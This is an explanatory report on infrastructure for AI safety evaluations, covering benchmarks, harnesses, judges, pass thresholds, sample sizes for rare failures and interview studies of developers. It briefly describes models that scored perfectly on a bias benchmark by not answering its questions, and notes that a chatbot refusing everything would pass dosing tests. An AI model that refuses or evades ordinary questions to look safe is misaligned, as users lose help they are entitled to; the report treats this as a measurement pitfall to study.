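# Benchmarks and evaluation infrastructure for AI safety: what developers lack and what could be shared

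## What a safety evaluation consists of and who has to run one

A safety evaluation is a systematic test of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system can cause harm, or tends to. Most systems tested today run on large language models, which produce text in reply to text and increasingly also operate other software. A common instrument is the benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which different people reuse to compare systems. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that covered 210 safety benchmarks, yet developers say that they cannot find what they need. There might still be too few benchmarks, or the existing ones might test the wrong things, be poorly made, be hard to access or be poorly maintained. Each of these problems calls for a different remedy.

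A hypothetical company of 12 people runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines in English and Spanish. The chatbot uses a model that another organisation trained, and it handles 20,000 conversations a day.

### One test item from start to finish

Suppose this company wants to know whether its chatbot gives dangerous dosing advice. It writes a test item: a user says in Spanish that she takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and asks how much ibuprofen she can take for a sore back. Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people on warfarin, so a safe answer warns her and refers her to a doctor or pharmacist. The item must include that criterion as well as the question. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from one of the companies that train the most capable models, proposes that two experts in the field, working separately, should reach the same verdict on whether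 an answer passes. If an item doesn't meet this standard, the score partly reflects flaws in the item. For example, the guide mentions a coding benchmark whose checks assumed that a script was at a particular file path, which the instructions never gave, so a system could do the work correctly and still fail.

A piece of software called a harness then sends the item to the model, runs any tools the model calls and records what happens. Without one, somebody has to paste questions into a chat window and keep notes, and nobody can repeat the test properly when the model changes. A faulty harness may be worse than none, because its precise numbers can make wrong results look reliable. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reported that trivial changes of format, such as labelling the options (1) instead of (A), moved accuracy on a popular multiple-choice test by about 5%.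 Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a software vendor's account of one engineer's work, describes a newer model that seemed to have improved. The model tended to add a limit to its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. When the engineer repaired the harness, much of the improvement disappeared.

An AI agent is a system that uses tools over a series of steps to reach a goal. Testing one also requires a test environment, an isolated computer system where the agent's mistakes cannot affect anything outside. The tester can inspect this environment to check what the agent did. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent announces that it has booked a flight, and the tester has to look in the database to see whether a reservation exists. Without an environment, the tester must either run an unproven agent on real accounts or trust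 its final message. The medicines chatbot only answers questions, so it doesn't need a test environment unless the company later lets it order refills.

Once the model has answered, a judge decides whether the answer is safe. The judge may be a person, a few lines of code or a second language model working from written criteria. Code is cheap and consistent but will reject a good warning that uses unexpected words. Pharmacists would judge better but cost far more. A language model can judge thousands of answers, but its verdicts vary from run to run. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, therefore asks evaluators to check a representative sample of these verdicts against human judgements.

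A single verdict means little, since a model can answer the same question differently the next time. Testers therefore run many items, each several times, and how they combine the verdicts depends on which risk concerns them. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts. Over three attempts, the chance that it succeeds every time is 0.75³, or about 42%, and the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. The 42% is the relevant figure for a chatbot whose every answer reaches a patient, because it needs to be consistent. The 98% is relevant if the concern is that a model could help an attacker who has time to retry.

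Good safety scores can also be misleading. In 2023, Anthropic found that some of its models scored exactly 0, meaning no bias, on BBQ, a benchmark for social stereotypes. One of BBQ's builders, who worked at the company, asked whether anyone had checked that the models were answering the questions, and it turned out they were not. A medicines chatbot that refused every question would pass every dosing item in the same way, so evaluators should measure usefulness alongside safety. Many benchmarks measure only safety, including 24 of the 40 reviewed in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026).

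If the chatbot handles 96% of the dosing items safely, whether that is good enough depends on a threshold, the lowest result the company decided in advance to accept. Without a threshold, the company can persuade itself afterwards that 96% is enough. One of the five benchmark builders whom Li and colleagues interviewed thought that this happens a great deal. He saw no clear consequence of a good or bad score, except that a company can say "oh, my product is okay". The last part of the evaluation is the decision, which might be to release the chatbot, repair and retest it, or stop it from answering dosing questions. The evaluation protects people only if its result affects that decision.

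### Models and products

The warfarin question could appear in three kinds of test. A capability test measures what a model can do at its best, so testers rewrite prompts and adjust settings until performance stops improving, and they may switch off the model's safeguards. A propensity test measures how likely the model is to behave in a certain way. A product test covers the finished application, with its filters, documents and users.

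Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, have good reason to test capability. If a model can plan a cyberattack, it needs safeguards, however rarely it would do so unprompted. Capability results are of rather little use to the medicines company. Almost any current model can state the toxic dose of a common painkiller, and a product for pharmacists would need that ability. The company needs to know how its own chatbot uses that knowledge when a worried parent or a suicidal teenager asks.

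The published score of the underlying model can be a poor guide to a product's safety, though developers are often tempted to use it as one. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark for general models, the models scored on their own behaviour ranged from 0.17 for Mistral Large to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 received 1.00, but only because moderation software at the provider's interface blocked the prompts before they reached the model. Those scores don't show what either model would do with a harmful request that the software missed. Scores can also be lower in other languages. On non-English prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 0.12 and Llama 3 8B lost 0.08, so an English result may overstate how safe the chatbot is in Spanish.

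The company then adds parts of its own. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, point out that most safety testing covers the general model, although three additions strongly affect an application's safety: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the retrieval pipeline (a search that feeds documents to the model) and the guardrails (filters on what goes in and out). If the medicines chatbot retrieves an outdated leaflet, it can give a wrong dose even if its model has an excellent record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists reliance on outdated information among the faults that may show up only in real use. Conversely, a strict filter may make a mediocre model acceptable for a narrow purpose.

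Even the model may differ from the one in the published test. The International Network warns that providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one compresses it to reduce computation.

Users are the hardest part to include in a test. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) use misinformation as an example. A tester can check whether a statement is accurate from the model's output alone, but learning whether people believe it requires a study with people, and learning how it spreads requires a study of the wider system. They cite a count from December 2023 in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system, though the share may have risen since. NIST (2024), the US standards agency, built the distinction into ARIA, a programme for testing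 applications. Model testing checks that an application does what its makers claim, red teaming attacks it to find out what could go wrong, and field testing brings in people who use it.

### Why safety is harder to standardise than ability

One can grade a computer program by running it, but grading an answer for safety requires a view of what counts as harm, and experts do not always share one. A benchmark builder in mental health told Li and colleagues that clinical psychiatrists struggle to identify harm within their own field. He held training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to get his experts to agree sufficiently. Another interviewee doubted that agreement was the right aim, because the stereotypes that matter in a Western setting may differ from those that matter elsewhere. She wanted benchmarks to cover the range of opinion.

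A builder who keeps only the items on which experts agree gets reliable scores but loses the borderline cases, and a medicines chatbot will face many of those. If the disputed items stay in, someone has to decide whose view counts, and the same answer may pass at one company and fail at another.

Whether an answer is harmful also depends on who receives it. Advice to take two ibuprofen tablets is fine for most adults with a sore back, but it could put someone on warfarin in hospital. A judge who sees only the answer cannot tell which kind of user received it. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) compares safety scores assigned with and without knowledge of the user's circumstances and finds statistically significant differences, though not in every comparison.

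Serious failures are also rare, so it takes many tests to show that their rate is acceptably low. Suppose the medicines company runs 1,000 test conversations, all typical of its real traffic, and finds no dangerous answer. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance stays above 5% for any p up to about 3/n, so 1,000 conversations without a failure cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, a failure rate of 3 in 1,000. At 20,000 conversations a day, that rate would produce 60 dangerous answers daily. To lower the bound to one a day, the company would need about 60,000 test conversations without a failure.

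Testers usually get around this by deliberately writing difficult items. They find failures sooner, but the failure rate on such a test no longer estimates the rate in actual use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends that builders calibrate their tests against how often each situation occurs in actual use, add a safety margin when they extrapolate, and acknowledge that passing guarantees nothing about risks outside the test.

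Weidinger and colleagues describe how doctors and regulators used a database of reported side effects to trace a rare inflammation of the heart to COVID-19 vaccines after the trials, then adjusted the dosage advice for boys and young men. There is little evidence of this kind to support tests of AI agents. According to the *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, nobody has checked the results of safety benchmarks for AI agents against data on real incidents.

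### Who runs the tests and what they can see

Frontier developers have the fullest view of the model. They can test it before and after adding safeguards, and they have logs from their own products. Industry interviewees told Li and colleagues that their internal evaluations draw on red teaming, user logs and user feedback, and change constantly. Companies rarely share these evaluations. Frontier developers know less about the inner workings of products that other companies build on their models.

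The medicines company is one of these other companies, the downstream developers. They know their own instructions, documents, filters and users, but they see only the model's outputs and whatever documentation its makers provide. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 practitioners and surveyed 86 about how they deal with this. Some built evaluation sets carefully, one picked questions at random and checked whether the answers seemed safe, and others relied on the reputation of the company behind the model. About 13% of those surveyed never collected users' feedback on failures, even though contact with users is the one advantage downstream developers have over everyone else.

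Outside evaluators test a model or product that they did not build. They include nonprofit organisations, consultancies, universities and government institutes. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* puts the number of evaluation organisations in the world at a few dozen. Outside evaluators bring specialised knowledge and some independence from the developer, but the developer decides what they can see and for how long. The developer, in turn, may know little about how they test. When an outside organisation audited Anthropic's models for dangerous capabilities, the auditors shared little about their methods in order to protect the test. The company later concluded that its engineers, had they known the details, could have helped the auditors find more.

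### Why the shortage is one of infrastructure

The warfarin item took a paragraph to describe, and a pharmacist could write fifty like it in a few days. The expense lies in evaluation infrastructure, which means everything a test needs besides the idea for it: data, software, computing, isolated environments, graders, experts, access to the system, and upkeep. Gao and colleagues use "infrastructure gaps" more narrowly, to mean missing artefacts and tools. NIST has also adopted the word. Defense One (2026) quotes a description of the agency's new voluntary testing scheme as infrastructure that provides "common data, metrics and scoring". The scheme starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it will not help the medicines company soon.

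These parts take a lot of work to build and much less to reuse. BBQ took eight people about six months, or roughly two person-years of work. Anthropic found no working open version of it, and one of its best engineers needed an uninterrupted week to implement and test the benchmark, about a hundredth of the original effort. Unless somebody publishes the code, every other company must repeat that week of work, which is significant for a firm of 12 people. Reuse also has running costs. Weidinger and colleagues report that a single run of HELM, a broad suite of tests from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models and used 20,000 hours on data-centre chips, although two companies waived their charges.

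Upkeep has the weakest support. NIST designed ARIA around a reusable testing environment that should last for years, but most benchmarks come from research teams that publish them and then turn to other projects. Of the five builders whom Li and colleagues interviewed, four had never updated their benchmarks and had no plans to. One of the four had meant to, but gave up because he could not find out whether anyone was using his work. Benchmarks have no equivalent of the version numbers and notices that warn users of software libraries when a release is out of date, so a company that downloads an old set of questions about medicines may have no way of knowing whether the advice in it still holds.

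## What developers say is missing

Most of the evidence about these gaps comes from interviews. Since 2024, five research groups have interviewed people who build AI products, test them or write benchmarks for them. Interviewees often complain that published benchmarks do not establish whether a product is safe enough to release, but they give different reasons. Some say the tests they need don't exist, while others know of plenty of benchmarks but learn little from them.

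### How widely developers share the complaint

Gao and colleagues used the widest range of sources, combining interviews, a survey and records of real failures. To find developers, they contacted 667 users of Hugging Face, a website where people publish models and datasets, which led to 13 interviews. They found five more participants among their professional contacts. The first version of their paper, *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, reports 18 interviews, but the later version includes only 16 because two participants gave no useful answers.

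The interviewers asked about "AI safety" without defining it. Participants took it to mean faults in their own products, such as invented facts, leaked personal data and offensive output. When someone brought up superintelligence, the interviewers steered the conversation back. The answers therefore cover roughly the problems that worry the medicines company, and have little bearing on the catastrophic risks that frontier developers test for.

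Six of the 16 developers raised what the researchers call evaluation and benchmark gaps. One said there was no metric for deciding whether a model was "safe enough". Another wanted a ready-made evaluation dataset, because the team had to build its own and found this hard to control. The researchers also noted a lack of standard datasets for particular kinds of failure and for less common cultures. A new dataset would help with some of this, but it wouldn't set the threshold for "safe enough".

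To learn how common such difficulties are, the researchers asked their 86 survey respondents, recruited through the online survey platform Prolific, to rate 11 challenges drawn from the interviews. Of these respondents, 85% agreed that the lack of benchmarks and metrics was a challenge. This figure is less striking beside the results for the other ten challenges, where agreement ranged from 64% to 87%, and the lack of benchmarks ranked seventh by average score.

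| Challenge | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Average survey score (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) |
|---|---|---|
| Too few people | 5 | 4.26 |
| Poor documentation of models and datasets | 4 | 4.26 |
| Gaps in technical knowledge | 3 | 4.21 |
| No system for monitoring the released product | 2 | 4.20 |
| Models that are hard to interpret | 4 | 4.17 |
| Unreliable methods | 7 | 4.13 |
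| Lack of benchmarks and metrics | 6 | 4.09 |
| Difficulty of tracking and updating a model over time | 4 | 4.08 |
| Unclear risk policies | 6 | 4.01 |
| Too little money and time | 6 | 4.00 |
| Safety measures that reduce performance | 3 | 3.72 |

With 86 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Survey respondents also tend to agree with the statements they are shown, and every statement in this survey named a problem. The survey supports the conclusion that most developers recognise the lack of benchmarks as a difficulty when someone points it out, but it gives no reason to rank that difficulty above a lack of staff or documentation.

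The shortages are also connected. One interviewee had no safety specialist to turn to, and another worked for a small company without a big budget. A small company needs a shared benchmark more than a large one does, because it cannot easily write its own. But it will gain little from the benchmark if nobody there can choose it, run it and interpret the result.

Few of these developers worked on products like the medicines chatbot. Only two of the 16 interviewees and about 9% of survey respondents described a safety-critical system, one whose failure could kill someone or seriously damage property or the environment. Gao and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to such systems, which usually face much stricter rules.

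They then compared the developers' worries with 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. Two of the researchers sorted the incidents into categories from the interviews. About half involved unreliable models and about a third involved harmful or biased output, both problems that interviewees had often mentioned. Yet 31% involved people using a system irresponsibly or outside its purpose, which survey respondents had rated the least important of eight concerns.

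The comparison is loose because the database depends on what people choose to submit, and 43% of its incidents involve image-processing systems, which only 15% of the respondents had described building. Still, it points to a weakness in any list of missing tests that comes from developers, because they can only notice that they lack a test for a harm they have thought of. One interviewee admitted that he had dealt with the problems he could see, not those he didn't expect. The medicines company might complain that it has no dosing questions in Spanish without noticing that it also has no test for users who ask the chatbot to diagnose them.

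### What developers do instead

Despite these gaps, 14 of the 16 people Gao and colleagues interviewed tested for failures in some way, and ten put together a dataset to do so. The developer who tested with randomly picked questions had collected documents on sensitive topics from a code-sharing site. Another took question-and-answer pairs that assumed American culture and rewrote them to fit other traditions. A third used a language model to write test questions. An interviewee in customer support could check for hallucinations, which are statements a model makes up, by comparing answers with transcripts of real support conversations.

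Grading methods varied just as much. Some developers used a language model to check for bias or harmful output, and one used an automatic score to pick out weak answers for people to review. Eight of the 16 developers relied at least partly on their suppliers' reputation. One said that many people choose Meta's models, and that you then don't need to think too much about the ethical side.

About three-quarters of survey respondents said that they built evaluation datasets regularly or treated this as a priority, so many of those who agreed that benchmarks were lacking must have had some tests of their own. Their complaint may mainly be that they have no standard to compare these tests against. Only 16% of respondents gave low priority to testing how the model itself behaves, but 27% gave low priority to testing for misuse, the area where incident records also suggest that developers pay too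 little attention.

Companies with more resources build more formal tests of their own. *More than Marketing* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews held in September 2024 with 19 people in the United States, of whom eight worked on products or invested in them, eight did research and three worked on policy. Many of the product and policy people were developing benchmarks for their specific uses. An AI engineer who did so for industrial customers kept the data private and made sure that model providers could not train on it. A scientist who tested safety features could not use public benchmarks because his company defined safety by its own policy. The chief technology officer of another company used no automated tests, because no benchmark covered the kind of data his customers cared about and improvements to the product were often too subtle to detect without a manual check.

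Large firms also test informally. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews, held between February and May 2025, with 19 people who worked on products built on language models, in organisations from startups to Fortune 500 companies. The practices it describes begin with "vibe checks", in which somebody tries the product and judges by feel whether the answers are good. The paper also summarises a study of Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, with 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, which found that manual testing took up about 77% of the teams' effort and that only 36% had proper evaluation mechanisms. Microsoft is one of the largest software companies in the world, so a lack of money cannot fully explain why teams work this way.

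van der Maden and colleagues defend vibe checks as a necessary adaptation to models whose output varies from one attempt to the next. They would rather help practitioners make such checks systematic than replace them with new metrics. This is persuasive where the aim is to find unexpected faults, since someone who reads the answers can notice a problem for which nobody has written a test. A policy researcher whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed valued this kind of testing for a related reason: it was more or less the only method that a new type of model would not make obsolete.

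Vibe checks, however, are a poor way to find rare dangers. If the medicines chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 3 of every 1,000 conversations, someone who reads 50 typical answers has only about a 14% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.997⁵⁰). A small company could check its product by hand every week for a month and truthfully report that it had seen nothing wrong.

Better measurement doesn't help, either, if nobody can act on the result. van der Maden and colleagues found teams that had collected evaluation data but could not use it to make improvements, because they could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the document search or the model. If the medicines chatbot leaves the bleeding warning out of its Spanish answer about warfarin, the model may not know about the interaction, the search may have fetched the wrong leaflet, or the company's instruction to keep answers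 short may have made the model omit it. The test result is the same in all three cases. To find the cause, the company would have to rerun the question with one part changed, for instance with the correct leaflet supplied by hand. That requires a harness that lets it swap parts of its product, which a list of questions with a scoring rule doesn't include.

### Why a good score settles so little

Everyone Hardy and colleagues interviewed used benchmarks to compare models. A low score could be reason enough to reject a model, but a high score was not enough to clear it for release. If a new version of the medicines chatbot falls from 96% to 80% on last month's questions, something has probably broken, even if the questions are mediocre. If it rises to 98%, the company knows the chatbot has improved on these questions, but not whether they resemble what patients ask.

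It is less clear how often a bad score stops a release. A research engineer called very poor results a "hammer blow" that could end a project. The scientist who tested safety features had seen a colleague work late to replace a version of a model before its release. But a software developer said he had never seen anyone launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark; people made minor changes to the code and moved on.

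Researchers often needed only to show an improvement. One said that a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. Product and policy people wanted to know how well a system performs in absolute terms, which they can't learn from a comparison. The engineer with industrial customers gave the example of a legal benchmark on which all the models score between 70% and 80%. A company might consider that good enough or wait for 95%, but 70% would look excellent if human lawyers scored 60% on the same questions.

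*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same difficulty in a different group. It draws on interviews, held between June and August 2024, with 12 people whose work included testing for such harms. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans a social group, shows it in a worse light than others or fails to recognise that it exists. One participant complained that after running a test "you end up with a number" and must then decide when it becomes a problem. Counting the developer who had no metric for "safe enough", interviewees in three separate groups could obtain a score but didn't know what to conclude from it. The three research teams asked different questions of different people, so this is among the better-supported findings in these studies.

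The participants in the study by Harvey and colleagues knew of a range of public datasets and tools, but no more than two of them used any given one. Five said they could not use any public instrument because none was useful to them. All 12 had rejected instruments because they were not specific enough to their product. One needed tests for workplace scenarios, but the available ones covered ordinary chat. Another pointed out that a public list of racial stereotypes may have little to do with the stereotypes that appear in a particular system.

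Poor quality also discouraged participants from using public datasets. One opened a dataset intended to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many samples merely contained gendered words. Another said every public benchmark their team used had a few rows that made no sense, which cast doubt on the rest. Half the participants were uncomfortable using public datasets at all, because a model may have seen the test items in training.

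No participant had rejected an instrument because its results changed with a detail that shouldn't matter, although researchers have documented many instruments with this problem. Harvey and colleagues suspect that participants discarded most instruments as invalid or too general before checking whether the results were stable. If they are right, a benchmark could fit a product well and pass every check its users think of, but still give scores that change with the format of the questions.

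Some participants also put off measuring harms that they had no clear way to reduce. One explained that there are only so many hours in a week. That is a sensible way to ration time, but it can leave a serious harm unmeasured, and then nobody has the data to argue for reducing it.

Some features of the study may have increased the number of complaints. The interviewers asked about seven desirable qualities, such as validity and specificity, and whether instruments had fallen short of them. Many of the researchers had done this work in industry, and some had met the same problems. Few people responded to the invitations, and the researchers say that the interviews cannot show how common each difficulty is. Half of the participants worked for big technology companies, where a team that rejects a public dataset can often write a replacement from its own data. Rejecting a dataset is therefore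 less of a problem for such a team than for a firm of 12 people.

### What the builders of benchmarks hear back

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and colleagues interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks, four then working in industry and one in academia. The builders had hopes for benchmarks. One thought they could hold model developers to a standard the developers had not set themselves, and perhaps make government rules testable. But none of those in industry described using published benchmarks to evaluate safety at work.

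The builders also heard little about whether anyone else used their benchmarks. One dropped his plans for updates for this reason, although he had put his benchmark on Hugging Face and presented it at a conference. Even two builders who had tailored or piloted their benchmarks with real clients lacked this information. Li and colleagues suggest that a standards body such as NIST could collect it.

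The only builder who kept his benchmark up to date assumed that companies would soon collect any published question as training data. He said a question was valid only until he shared it with anyone, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset and treated its replacement as a recurring cost. He also pointed out that bad advice about the weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy had recently become common online, an example that would matter to the medicines company. A set of medicine questions written earlier might not cover either drug, so a chatbot could score well on it while repeating the bad advice.

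The builder in mental health would need new data to update his benchmark, and such data are hard to obtain in his field. For the others, updating took too much time and money for work that brought little reward. Two participants in the interviews by Hardy and colleagues also had the impression that other researchers place little value on such work. The scientist who tested safety features said that people think of a benchmark as a dataset that anyone can put together. A doctoral student complained that researchers cannot publish without benchmark results, but that conferences will probably reject a paper that offers a new benchmark and no new method. If this is typical, students have good reason to avoid building benchmarks and even more reason to avoid maintaining them.

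Five benchmark builders cannot represent a whole field, particularly since Li and colleagues found them mainly through their own professional network. The builders worked on mental health, bias, toxic language, human well-being, the range of human values and methods of evaluation. None was described as a specialist in tests of cyberattacks or of AI agents, where practices may differ. The interviewers tried to confine the conversation to changes in what counts as harmful, but the builders kept returning to leaked test items and to benchmarks on which every model scores near the maximum. This makes their testimony about those two problems more credible, since they evidently met them often enough to raise them unprompted.

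### Missing tests or uninformative ones

The studies seem to contradict each other on whether developers lack benchmarks. Developers told Gao and colleagues that benchmarks and metrics were lacking, but Hardy and colleagues concluded that their participants had plenty of benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues analysed their interviews using a theory of why people adopt new technology, which considers whether a tool is easy to use, whether others expect people to use it, whether there is support for it, and whether it does its job. Public benchmarks did well on everything except the last. People in product and policy work did not think they could learn enough from the scores.

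Part of the contradiction comes from people describing the same situation in different words. If the medicines company finds a public set of English multiple-choice questions from medical exams, one employee might say that there is no benchmark for a Spanish-speaking patient who wants to take ibuprofen. Another might say that there is a medical benchmark, but it is no use. This situation is probably common. In the study by Hardy and colleagues, a participant researching medical benchmarks had found that results on multiple-choice questions did not carry over well to clinical settings. One developer interviewed by Gao and colleagues said that public benchmarks often don't match a project's tasks and domains. Gao and colleagues categorized this remark as poor documentation, so their count of six people with a benchmark gap omits at least one complaint about fit.

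The two teams also spoke to people with different knowledge. Hardy and colleagues looked for people who had used benchmarks or had deliberately decided against them, so their participants already knew what was available. Gao and colleagues studied developers who reuse models trained by others, and 86% of those surveyed agreed that gaps in technical knowledge were a challenge. Gao and colleagues suspect that many methods for testing bias, toxic output and reliability exist in research papers but never reach the developers who need them. Some developers who say there is no benchmark may therefore just not have come across one, and a good catalogue would help them more than another dataset.

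This explanation is plausible but untested, because all five studies rely on what people said about their work. None of the researchers gave developers a product, watched them search for a suitable test and then checked what they had overlooked. Such an experiment would be fairly cheap and would help separate tests that don't exist from those that developers fail to find.

The purpose of a benchmark also matters. A researcher with a new training method needs to know whether it beats the old one, and a widely used standard test is well suited to that, even if its questions are somewhat artificial. The medicines company has to decide whether strangers can rely on its product's answers about warfarin, so it needs a test of that product and a threshold for passing. In Hardy and colleagues' study, the participants most satisfied with benchmarks could directly measure the ability they cared about.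 In speech recognition, for example, the share of words a system gets wrong is very close to what users care about, but there is rarely such a convenient measure for safety.

The finding that benchmarks are easy to use may not hold for safety benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues asked about all kinds of AI benchmarks, and several participants were thinking of well-known tests of general ability such as MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) examines the published code of 31 safety benchmarks covering hallucination, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) and prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads). Only 39% of the code repositories ran without modification, and only 16% had flawless installation guides. An experienced research engineer may see an afternoon of repairs as normal, but a developer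 at a small company may give up and conclude that no usable tool exists.

Repairs can also make results inconsistent, since two teams that fix the same benchmark differently may no longer be running the same test. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* reports that researchers more often adopt benchmarks with working code and prominent authors, but they don't favor those that follow code quality standards. A company that picks the benchmark it sees cited most often will therefore probably get one that works, but not necessarily one that was carefully built.

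The evidence for a shortage of tests is strongest for particular groups of users. The developer who rewrote American questions for other cultures did so because the existing material did not cover those cultures, so a better catalogue would not have helped. For widely studied harms in English, the interviews point more towards tests that fit developers' needs poorly, are of doubtful quality or produce scores with no agreed meaning.

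Large companies avoid these problems by writing private tests from their own data. The medicines company also has such data, from its users' conversations with the chatbot. But somebody has to pick out the conversations that matter and decide which answers were safe, and a firm of 12 people has to fit that in alongside all its other work.

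## Deciding what to test and how safe is safe enough

Before the medicines company downloads a benchmark or writes its own questions, it has to decide which failures matter and how many it can tolerate. Older safety-critical industries have methods for this, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) compares those methods with what AI developers do. In outline, the company should describe the product and its users, list the harms that could result, rate their severity, estimate how often each risky situation arises, set a tolerable failure rate, and name the person who may accept the remaining risk.

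### Uses, harms and severity

The description should include uses that the company doesn't intend. The medicines chatbot is meant to explain leaflets and doses, but people will also ask it to diagnose a rash or say how many tablets would be fatal. Unintended use is common in the incident records that Gao and colleagues examined, yet according to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The company should also list who could get hurt, because it often isn't the person typing. A parent may ask on behalf of a child, or a carer on behalf of a man with failing kidneys.

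The company must also decide which parts of the product to test. Its model comes from one supplier and its leaflets may come from another. Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way to list such dependencies or to divide responsibility for them. If every party tests only its own part, nobody checks whether the model reads the leaflet's dosing table correctly.

The harms on the list will differ widely in severity. A wrong description of a tablet's colour causes confusion, a missing warning about ibuprofen and warfarin could put someone in hospital, and a tenfold error in a child's dose could kill. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale. Without such a reason, nobody can tell whether a 4 on a five-point scale is twice or a thousand times as bad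 as a 2.

The same paper includes a small trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health that handles severity more openly. It uses four levels of urgency from a clinical assessment, which experts converted into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. One case at the top level therefore counts as much as ten at the second-lowest. A critic can dispute these weights, which is an advantage over an unexplained scale. A pharmacist could draw up similar weights for the medicines company.

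### Why benchmark scores lack a pass mark

For 166 of the 210 benchmarks, the main or only result is a pass or failure rate, which is enough to rank models. But how many failures are acceptable depends on things the builder of a general benchmark doesn't know: how many people use a product, how often they end up in the risky situation, and what a bad answer does to them.

Other industries express safety limits as rates of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in 1,000,000 as broadly acceptable. Both rules specify a harm, a rate and a unit of exposure. A benchmark score of 96% also implies a failure rate, but that rate is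 per test item rather than per unit of real-world use, such as a patient treated.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, says that no major jurisdiction has yet decided what failure rates are acceptable for high-risk AI. It argues that this decision requires public deliberation, and that neither engineers nor companies certifying themselves can make it. That is persuasive in principle, but the medicines company can't wait for a public consultation. If it launches without setting a limit, it still accepts some rate of harm but doesn't know what that rate is.

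### From refusal rates to rates of exposure

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes a formula that turns a benchmark score into something closer to a risk:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

The refusal rate is the share of a benchmark's harmful requests that a model declines. The prevalence is the share of real messages that fall into the same category. The paper takes it from WildChat, a collection of about a million exchanges between people and a chatbot. For Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, the formula gives these results:

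| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence in real use | Calibrated frequency | Per million messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.848 | 7.9 × 10⁻³ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 0.806 | 5.93 × 10⁻² | 1.15 × 10⁻² | 11,500 |

The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are close, yet the estimate for sexual content is almost ten times as high, mainly because people ask for it more often. A shorter table for this model swaps the entries for these two categories, so readers should use the full table in the paper's appendix. A few figures for other models also need recomputing. For example, Llama 3 8B refused 90% of self-harm requests, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁵ rather than the printed 9 × 10⁻⁵.

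The formula counts every answer other than a refusal as harmful. If someone mentions self-harm and the model replies with sympathy and a helpline number, the reply counts as a failure. The company can't use the formula as it stands for its medicines chatbot, because the right answer to the warfarin question is a warning. It would have to replace the refusal rate with the share of answers that a pharmacist judges safe.

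The formula also ignores severity. Claude 3 Opus refused more of the requests involving self-harm, hate and violence than Llama 3 8B did. But Llama looks safer when the four categories are added up, with about 13,700 unrefused requests per million messages compared with about 20,000 for Opus. Sexual content is so common that it determines which model has the lower total, and much of it may be far less harmful than instructions for an attack.

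An extended version of the formula therefore multiplies by severity as well. The paper uses it to estimate what a chatbot with 10,000 queries a day might owe for copyright infringement. It multiplies a failure rate of 0.6%, a 1% share of relevant queries, a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, 3.65 million queries a year and damages of $31,591. The result is about $14,000 a year, which the paper rounds to $10,000. But the damages figure is the midpoint of US awards on a logarithmic scale. If the awards follow a bell curve on that scale, a few huge ones raise their ordinary average to about $400,000 and the estimate to more than $170,000. Counting only the harms that lead to lawsuits makes sense in a budget, but a medicines company that did the same would ignore every injured patient who doesn't sue.

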